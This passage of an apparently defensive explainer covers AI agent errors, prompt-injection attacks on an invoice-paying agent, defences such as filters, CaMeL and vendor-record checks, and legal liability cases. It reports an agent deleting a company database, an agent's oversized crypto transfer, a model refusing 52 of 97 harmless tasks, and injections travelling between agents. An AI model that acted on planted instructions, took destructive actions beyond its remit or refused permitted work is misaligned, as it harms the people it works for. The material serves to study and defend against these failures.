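Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, little better than the commercial models of 2024. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8% and did not stand out as earlier open models had. These figures come from a November revision that checked every name against the live registries. The revision lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, mostly because earlier versions had counted some correct code as errors.

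The study did not cover agents. Their rate may be lower because they can look up a package before installing it. But when an agent installs packages on its own, no programmer has a chance to notice an odd name.

The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach the customers of several AI companies at once, although the registries' rules block some of them.

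Criminals do not seem to be doing this on a large scale yet. Of 2,282 invented names, somebody registered 25 (about 1%) within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders also register such names. Churilov's list of the 104 names was accidentally public during those six months, but those names were not registered noticeably more often than the rest. The study was so small that it could detect only a large effect.

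The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small, locally run models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. An agent that checks only whether a package exists would install them.

Slopsquatting combines the two versions of the invoice case. The model makes up a package name without an attacker's influence, as in version B, but a criminal profits from the result, as in version A. Anyone blamed for the loss can argue that the criminal caused it. The claimant can reply that the attack worked only because the model's error was predictable enough to exploit.

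### The deleted PocketOS database

On 25 April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described on X how an AI agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), reports that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others. Many people online blamed Crane instead.

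Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, adds that the agent apologised afterwards, but mistakenly describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic. Anthropic develops Claude, and a separate company makes Cursor. The difference matters to anyone seeking compensation because Anthropic is the developer, Cursor's maker is a supplier and PocketOS is the deployer.

By early May the loss looked less severe. In *Cruce de cables*, Wicho (2026) calls it temporary and attributes it to questionable cloud infrastructure combined with an attempt to reconcile some data.

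This evidence supports the conclusion that the agent triggered the deletion and had permission to do so, but it is much weaker on why the agent did it. The agent may have mistaken the live database for something less important, as in the case Antipov describes. It may have identified the database correctly and recklessly deleted it to fix a problem. Or the cloud service may have deleted more than the agent requested. Only the first would count as a hallucination under the broader definition that covers actions unfaithful to the environment.

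The apology doesn't settle the question, because a model generates explanations of its past behaviour the way it generates any other text, and those explanations can also be hallucinations. A log of the agent's tool calls and the text it read before each one would be better evidence.

Another deletion shows that the cause can be ordinary software. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another. A program that deletes a folder without checking for such links can destroy files elsewhere on the disk, even if the model has stated nothing false. It is therefore premature to call the PocketOS deletion a hallucination.

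### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading agent that ran on OpenClaw. Its creator, OpenAI employee Nik Pash, announced on 20 February 2026 that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 worth of the cryptocurrency Solana (SOL) and told it to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *AI agent accidentally gifts entire 441K memecoin holdings*.

Two days later, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, about $300, for a medical expense. Rabbit, in *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, reports that the agent instead sent 52.439 million LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the supply, worth around $250,000 on paper. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) values them at about $441,000. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding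 an X Wallet*, the recipient could sell only about $40,000 worth because there were few buyers. Anyone claiming compensation for such a transfer would first have to establish which of these figures was the loss.

The reports also disagree about the cause. Finance Magnates describes a coding error that made the agent send a thousand times the intended 52,439 tokens. The intended amount would have been worth about $250 at the paper price, close to what the user had requested. The Bitcoin Street Journal blames a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance but left its wallet files intact, so the agent mistook its entire holding for tokens it had just bought.

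The size of the transfer makes the crash a more likely cause than a misplaced decimal point. SolanaFloor reported in its headline that the agent gave away its entire holding, and a decimal error would have matched the whole balance only by coincidence. Both errors may still have contributed.

If the crash was the cause, the agent acted on a false belief about its own wallet, which fits the broader definition of hallucination. It fits the narrower one only if the model stated a false balance as fact, and the crash could have led to the error without that if the agent failed to check its balance. It is safest to call this a transfer error that probably followed a loss of stored information. The user's appeal explains why the agent sent anything, but not the size of the transfer.

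### What hallucination rates measure

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, where they work, released an updated question set in October 2026. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it:

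hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The GPT figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
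| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | October 2026 |

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has the best accuracy on the test, at 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Dividing that by the 21% it failed to get right gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. A model with half that rate could still give more false answers overall if it knew much less.

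For a deployer, the rate is most useful as a measure of how often the agent guesses when it lacks a fact. If a vendor's account number is missing, a model that guesses half the time is more dangerous than one that guesses 4% of the time, even if the first model knows more. However, the test measures recall of facts, and a model may behave differently when it has tools and a document to consult.

Other tests can give very different figures. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day 2%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A promise of a low hallucination rate commits a supplier to very little unless the contract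 names the test.

Some newer tests are closer to the work agents do. Harvey LAB-AA gives agents 120 legal tasks and compares each finished document with its sources. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has agents carry out business tasks in several steps and grades the final state of the databases, so an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting success. Because both tests score the finished work, a low score can have causes other than hallucination, and neither score measures how likely a particular tool call is to contain an invented value.

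### Errors over many steps

The formula for repeated attacks also applies to an agent's own errors. If each step independently goes wrong with probability 0.5%, the chance of at least one error in 40 steps is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Over 300 steps it is about 78%. An agent that is right 99.5% of the time at each step would therefore get through most 40-step tasks without an error but few 300-step tasks.

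Like attacks, errors are rarely independent. They cluster because later steps build on early mistakes. An average error rate of 0.5% per step means an average of 0.2 errors per 40-step task. If errors always came in groups of four, only about 5% of tasks would contain any, rather than the 18% expected if errors were independent, but more would go wrong in each of those tasks.

Some steps are also harder than others. In Churilov's study, every model invented package names more often for Python than for JavaScript. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5.1% of Python package mentions were invented, compared with 1.7% of JavaScript mentions. An average rate therefore understates the risk for an agent that mostly does the harder kind of work.

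An agent can also recover. If it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the error message goes into the prompt and the model can choose another, whereas a payment to the wrong account produces no such message. The calculation counts the failed installation as an error even though it does almost no harm.

Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard on four leading models in which the model answers a question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. This reduced wrong answers, but also correct ones. The safeguard works when a model's guesses vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday, but not when a common cause leads the model to make the same mistake both times.

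Using a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, but models can make the same ones. All five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names. Churilov suggests that they may have learned these misleading names from the same public tutorials and documentation. A company that has one model check another's work therefore can't multiply their error rates to find the chance that both are wrong.

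## Checking outside information before an agent acts on it

In the invoice agent's cycle, the thief's text arrives with the email at step 3, but the invented account number first appears in the payment call at step 4. A check on incoming email can't catch version B because the false number doesn't exist yet. A check on the finished payment order, between steps 4 and 5, can catch both versions. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for the software that runs agents, recommends holding every model output until it passes fixed rules.

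### Where the data came from and what form it takes

A source check tests whether a message came from the sender it names. Mail software can do this with a digital signature that the sender's domain attaches to each message. The check stops a thief who uses another domain to pose as the vendor. It fails if the thief has broken into the vendor's mailbox, or if a genuine source carries text from outsiders, as many web pages do. It also doesn't help in version B, where the invoice is genuine.

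The result of a check is more useful if it stays attached to the data. Tallam and Miller (2025) propose in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that software tag every value from an uploaded file with its origin. A rule could then keep those values out of irreversible actions until someone authorises an exception.

A format check accepts data only in a fixed form. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and may return only "yes" or "no". The most an attacker can do with a malicious file is have it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real one.

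Code can require a bank account field to contain the right number of digits, which blocks a planted sentence. The thief's account number still passes because it is valid. Invented numbers are somewhat more likely to fail, because some numbering systems include check digits calculated from the other digits. A random international bank account number (IBAN) would pass that test only about one time in a hundred. The number in version B also passes, because it belongs to a real account.

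### Filters and trained resistance

A filter scans incoming text and removes or flags anything that resembles an injection. Developers also train models to ignore planted instructions. Filters in particular can perform very well against a fixed list of known attacks but much worse against an attacker who adapts.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an automated attacker. The attacker had six rounds to improve and learned only whether its attempts had worked. Much of the testing used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The table gives the attack success rates against three filters, each protecting an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

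| Filter | Fixed attack | Adapting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

PIGuard's rate rose only to 4.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model, so a filter's score depends partly on the model it is used with. PIGuard and ProtectAI also cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

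The attack's success also depended on how fully the user specified the task. Against PIGuard, the adapting attacker succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, an injection can look like one of the document's legitimate instructions. Paying an invoice falls in between, since the user names the action but the agent takes the amount and payee from a file.

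Defences that only change the wording of the prompt are even weaker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tests two of them, one that marks off trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine set-ups meant to keep secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail used ordinary code to check each reply before delivery, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Code suits that task unusually well because a program can search a reply for a password it already knows. The closest equivalent for payments is to check the recipient against a list of accounts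 the company already pays.

Training has made models more resistant to prompt injection, but none was immune in a large public test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept rising in proportion to attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas. However, they knew more about their targets than most real attackers would.

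Caution can also keep an agent from completing legitimate work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a version of AgentDojo, perhaps because the test environment resembled an attack.

Some suppliers now design their products on the assumption that some checks will fail. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells agent controls to banks, told Constantin that no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (*Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking*, 2026). His company still screens incoming content, and its platform blocks requests by default when a safety check is down. Even a filter that caught every injection would let version B through, because the invoice contains no planted text.

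### CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions

If a model can't reliably ignore planted instructions, the software around it can limit their effect. One way is to have the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside data. For example, an agent asked to send today's schedule to the boss commits to two tool calls, one that reads the calendar and one that emails the boss, before it sees any calendar entry. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that text planted in the calendar then can't add a third call, though it can change what the email says.

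In 2023, Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed a stricter arrangement that uses two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results only by name, for example by telling the software to display "email-summary-1".

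Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and published a successor, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates the gap with a request to send Bob a document when his email address is in meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so text planted there can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

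CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. Applied to the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. The privileged model receives the employee's request to pay the day's invoices, and nothing else.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the emails, extract the payee, amount and account number from each, and make the payments.
3. A special interpreter runs the program. When it needs a value from an email, it has the quarantined model extract it in a fixed format.
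4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that somebody wrote in advance. It then makes the call, blocks it or asks the user.

The labels follow a simple rule, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out for this family of designs. Let T stand for trusted and U for untrusted. If a value *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

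label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U

In words, one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. An account number extracted from an email is always untrusted, even if it is correct.

In version A, the hidden text can't make a CaMeL agent forward the mailbox or add a transfer, because the program contains no such step. It can still make the quarantined model return the thief's account number. That number has the correct format and goes into the correct field, so only the rule at step 5 can stop the payment. Without a rule about payees, the agent pays the thief. If the rule requires a trusted account number, the software blocks every genuine payment along with the thief's, since all the numbers came from emails. To pay ordinary invoices without constant interruptions, the company has to give the software a list of trusted accounts. CaMeL then ensures that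 the software checks the list, but it relies on the list to distinguish the vendor's account from the thief's.

The labels show where a value came from, not whether it is true. If the quarantined model hallucinates an account number while reading an invoice, the number is labelled untrusted and a strict rule will block it. But if the privileged model hallucinates the number and writes it into the program, the number counts as trusted because that model receives only trusted material, and the payment goes through. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that designs like these can't guarantee safety against hallucinations or misread tasks.

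### What the protection costs

Tallam and Miller give CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%, which is the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper. A later version raised it. According to Kolluri and colleagues, designs of this kind have reduced task completion on the benchmark by up to 30%. In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

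Two less strict designs lost at most seven percentage points in the same comparison. Progent limits which tools an agent may call, and ROPE lets a sensitive value through only if it traces back to the user. Attack success stayed at or below 11% in every category of task. ROPE and AutoDojo share several authors, so an outside test of ROPE would be stronger evidence.

CaMeL lowers the task completion rate less for stronger models. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, the rate fell by 21.6 points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

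Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens an invoice and finds a reference to a credit note can then read the credit note. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that step. Some failures resembled those caused by corrupted input, although no attacker was involved. When a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the main agent used that data without detecting the mismatch.

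CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which describes a rival design, attributes this to the long programs the model has to write. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They also warn that a large organisation might need separate rules for hundreds of tools and would have to keep those rules consistent.

### The successors of 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee breaks when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. The user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The first two agents safely handled text planted in the applicant database as data. The main agent then put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants'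 details to an outsider.

The multi-CaMeL defence gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instructions. On 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. The agents also ran without rules about data, so the result shows that planted text could not add actions, but not that the values in permitted actions were correct.

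Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write the entire plan in advance, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers could no longer add actions to the plan, but a misleading image on the screen could still send the agent down the wrong branch.

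*Flowsh* (2026) applies data tracking to agents that type commands. No attack succeeded in its tests, even when attackers fully controlled the model's output after an injection. It also completed more tasks than any other defence that blocked every attack.

### Comparing the account number with a record

Ordinary code can compare the account number in the payment order with two things, the invoice and the company's own records.

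Comparing the payment order with the invoice takes little computation. If the number in the order appears nowhere in the email, the model made it up or miscopied it. This check catches version B but misses version A, because the thief's number is in the email. CaMeL does almost the reverse, protecting well against planted instructions but poorly against information the model invents.

The comparison with the company's vendor record catches a wrong account number whether a thief or a model supplied it. The code looks up the vendor, finds the account the company has paid before, and stops the payment if the numbers differ.

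The vendor record has to be independent of the agent. If the agent can edit it, an injection can change the record first, and the payment will then match. The record also has to identify the account's owner. A check that only confirms an account exists would pass both the thief's account and the stranger's, just as a check that a software package exists would pass a malicious package with an invented name. Code should do the comparison, since a model might misread a digit.

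Even if the account number matches, the agent could still invent the amount or pay the same invoice twice. To catch those errors, the software has to compare the invoice with the purchase order and with earlier payments. The account number check also doesn't work for every vendor. A new vendor has no account number on file, and a vendor that really has changed banks will fail the check.

### Calling the vendor

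When the record doesn't settle the matter, somebody can confirm the details through a separate channel, usually by telephone. This works even if the thief controls the vendor's mailbox, as long as the caller takes the number from the company's records and not from the email, where the thief could have planted a false one.

The check also depends on what the employee asks. In version B, if an employee asked whether the vendor sent a bill for $48,000, the vendor would truthfully say yes, and the money would still go to the stranger. The employee has to read the vendor the account number from the payment order, because the error is there and not in the invoice.

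Calls take time, so a company would probably reserve them for new vendors and changed details. If it lets an agent make the calls, it also needs to make sure the agent reports the answer correctly.

### Limits, delay and reversibility

Limits cap the damage an agent can do, but they don't test whether its actions are right. In May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) and partner agencies from four other countries advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access. An invoice agent may need only to read mail and draft payments. If it can also send them, a limit of $10,000 per payment would stop the $48,000 transfer in both versions. A thief could respond with several smaller requests, so the company also needs a daily limit. If that limit is $10,000 and an error takes five days to discover, the loss can't exceed $50,000.

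Software can also withdraw an agent's permissions while the agent works. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives computer-checked proofs about withdrawing tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. If the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call, the injection can't cause a leak of anything that the agent's task wouldn't have disclosed anyway. Withdrawing the tools any later leaves a gap in this protection. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call.

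An invoice agent can't work this way because it has to read the invoice before it pays. Dongol's proofs also cover only attacks that leak data, so they don't apply to one that redirects a payment without leaking anything.

The company might hold every payment to a changed account for 24 hours. This would help only if somebody checked the payment in the meantime, and the employee in the invoice example has already read that the invoice is paid. The delay would be more useful if the company started it by sending the amount and the last digits of the account to the vendor's known address. The vendor could then spot either error before the money moved.

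Reversible actions need fewer checks. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers:

- Reading calendar entries or other open data needs only a basic check of the source.
- Changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if any of the data is untrusted.
- Wire transfers, external emails and other irreversible actions need full checks and approval through more than one factor, such as a password and a code sent to a phone.

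The international guidance quoted in LLRX's *Prompt Injection* similarly advises organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". Backups can make a deletion reversible if the agent has no access to them, but a company can't reverse a bank transfer once the recipient has moved the money on.

### How well people catch errors

Many agents ask a person to approve each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

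According to Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The figures come from a company that was arguing for fewer approval requests, and they concern programmers reviewing commands rather than accountants reviewing payments. Still, the decline within a session fits the common observation that people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

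Users rejected 39% of the coding agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and approve individual requests with little attention. People may also reject a plan as a matter of taste, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how well they catch errors.

One response is to ask people for approval less often. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that uses the trusted and untrusted labels to decide when it needs to ask. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that sought approval for every consequential action.

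Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of each of the ten actions. This is convenient but risky in version A, because an employee who vouches for an email also vouches for any hidden text in it. The tests relied on the assumption that a person would stop any harmful action, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%.

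The scope of the approval is just as important. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves sending a reply, and the software treats this as permission to send the next message, whatever it contains. An injection uses that permission to send private data, and the software then blocks the user's own reply because the permission has been used up. Requiring approval of the exact message mostly prevents this. For a payment, the employee should approve a particular amount to a particular account, and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* adds that approvals should expire.

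The request also has to give the person enough information to judge it. Flowsh tells the user which confidential information a command might leak and which protected files it might overwrite. An employee who sees only a vendor's name, an amount and a long account number has little chance of noticing that the account number is wrong. The decision becomes much easier if the screen shows the proposed account beside the one in the vendor record and highlights the difference.

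Reading the agent's final reply to the user cannot replace checking outside information beforehand. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if that reply gave no sign of it. Dziemian and colleagues add that the logs of an agent's tool calls are usually too long and complex for a person to inspect effectively.

### A second model as checker

Anthropic's coding agent now uses a second model by default. Vorwerck explains in *Running auto mode in production* that this model evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. It stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the human testers faced, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over a session.

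The checker did much worse in an outside test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% of the risky actions across 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many of these actions were file edits that never reached the checker. The two results are compatible if the checker is good at recognising plainly dangerous commands but poor at judging whether an ordinary-looking action, such as a payment to the wrong account, goes beyond what the user wanted.

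Willison objects to the whole approach, arguing that a checker that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. The objection is weaker for version B, where nobody is looking for errors the checker misses. There, a checker that catches 89% of errors would prevent 89% of the losses, if it can detect the errors at all.

Whether a second model can catch a wrong account number depends on what it receives. If it sees only the payment order, it can't tell a wrong number from a right one. If it rereads the invoice and code compares the two readings, the comparison will probably catch an invented number. It would miss the thief's number in version A, because both models would read that same number.

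### The two invoices run through the checks

The table assumes that the vendor is already in the company's records and that the agent can't edit them.

| Check | Version A: planted bank details | Version B: invented account number |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the email | Catches it unless the thief controls the vendor's mailbox | Misses it |
| Fixed format | Misses it | Misses it, though check digits catch most random numbers |
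| Filter or trained resistance | Sometimes catches it | Misses it |
| CaMeL without a rule about payees | Blocks added actions but can pay the thief | Misses it |
| CaMeL with a rule that the account must be trusted | Catches it | Catches it unless the planning model invented the number |
| Search for the number in the invoice | Misses it | Catches it |
| Vendor record | Catches it | Catches it |
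| Call to a known telephone number | Catches it | Catches it if the caller reads out the number from the payment order |
| Limit of $10,000 per payment | Stops the payment without identifying the error | The same |
| Delay of 24 hours | Catches it only if somebody looks | The same |
| Human approval | Unreliable unless the screen shows the recorded account | The same |
| Second model that rereads the invoice | Might notice the hidden text, but confirms the number | Probably catches it |

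Checking payments against the vendor record works best because the loss depends on which bank account receives the money, and this check can detect a wrong account whatever caused the error. It is weakest when a vendor really does change banks, because a thief would make the same claim. Somebody then has to call the vendor before changing the record. If the company instead lets the agent update the record from an email, a thief can change the account in March and wait. Even if the invoice that arrives in May is genuine, the payment will go to the thief and match the record.

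## When an agent's words and acts bind the business that deployed it

When no check stops a corrupted action, a court has to decide whether the agent's statement or act counts as the deployer's own. If it does, the deployer may have to keep a promise to a customer or honour an order placed with a seller, even though no employee saw it. Other rules determine whether a bank must refund an unauthorised payment and when a careless deployer owes compensation to a third party.

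### Why courts look for a person behind the software

An agent can't appear in court, and it can't pay damages because it owns nothing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the agent authorised what it did.

The law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX centre, call an AI agent a "phantom agent" because it affects people's legal rights but has no legal standing of its own. Their paper, summarised in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), separates an entity's legal status from the attribution of its acts. A court can attribute an agent's act to a company without deciding whether the agent is a person, just as courts attribute knowledge and intent to corporations, which have no minds.

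Some legal claims, such as fraud, depend on intent. For these, Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional: how far it went beyond its instructions, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and the setting in which it operated. These factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

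Courts could attribute an agent's act to a business by treating the agent as a tool. The business would then answer for whatever the agent does, as it does for the prices on its website. Alternatively, courts could borrow from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under agency law, an act binds the business (the principal) in three situations:

- Actual authority: the business gave permission, either expressly through an instruction or setting, or by implication, for example by repeatedly letting the agent do the same kind of thing.
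- Apparent authority: the business's own conduct led an outsider to believe, reasonably, that the agent had permission.
- Ratification: the business learned of an unauthorised act and knowingly kept the benefit.

A deployer will usually prefer agency law, because it lets the deployer argue that the AI agent exceeded its authority. But a legal agent has to consent to act for the principal, and software can't consent. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Courts may still apply the rules on authority by analogy.

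The supplier of an AI agent may also be liable, even when the agent's acts are attributed to the business that deployed it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed against a supplier of software for screening job applicants. The court accepted that the supplier could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its tools.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

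British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the best-known case on a company's responsibility for its chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

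Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount within days. Air Canada refused it, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers' description of the airline's position, though commentators often attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a human employee had given the advice, since companies are commonly held responsible for what their staff tell customers.

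Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers didn't have to check one part of its website against another. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

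The damages were the difference between the price Moffatt had paid for the flights and their price at the reduced fare. Moffatt therefore received the discount the chatbot had described, although the claim was based on carelessness, not a contract.

The decision has limited value as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it doesn't come from a court, and Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. An employee represented Air Canada, which supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor any information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the error may not have come from a language model. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from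 earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

Air Canada offered almost no evidence about its precautions. A deployer that had tested its chatbot and monitored its answers could more easily contest a finding of carelessness. It could accept that the chatbot's words were its own and still argue that it had taken reasonable care.

### The German rulings on invented answers

German courts have examined attribution more closely. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely told a user that its two managing doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, has published the judgment.

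The clinic said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own, accurate texts. If so, the false titles were hallucinations. The clinic also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that no human had decided on its answers, and that nobody could tell what had caused the error.

The court rejected these arguments because the clinic controlled how the chatbot communicated. After the complaint, the clinic had a new instruction and a filter for the word "Facharzt" (specialist) added, which ended the false answers. The court compared the chatbot to software that assembles contracts from a customer's answers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated what that software does as the conduct of the business behind it. The clinic's decision to use the chatbot was enough to make it responsible for the answers, even though nobody had decided on them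 individually.

The court used the correction of the chatbot's error to show that the chatbot's answers were the clinic's own conduct. Whether the clinic had been careless is a separate question, and being able to correct an error afterwards doesn't prove that the clinic could have foreseen it.

Sixteen days later, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), applied similar reasoning to Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Two related publishing companies had complained that the summaries associated them with scams and subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links.

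German law has long protected search engines in such cases, generally making them act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation. The court refused to extend that protection to the summaries for several reasons:

- The summaries answered the query in their own words and with their own structure, beginning with "Yes" and ending with advice.
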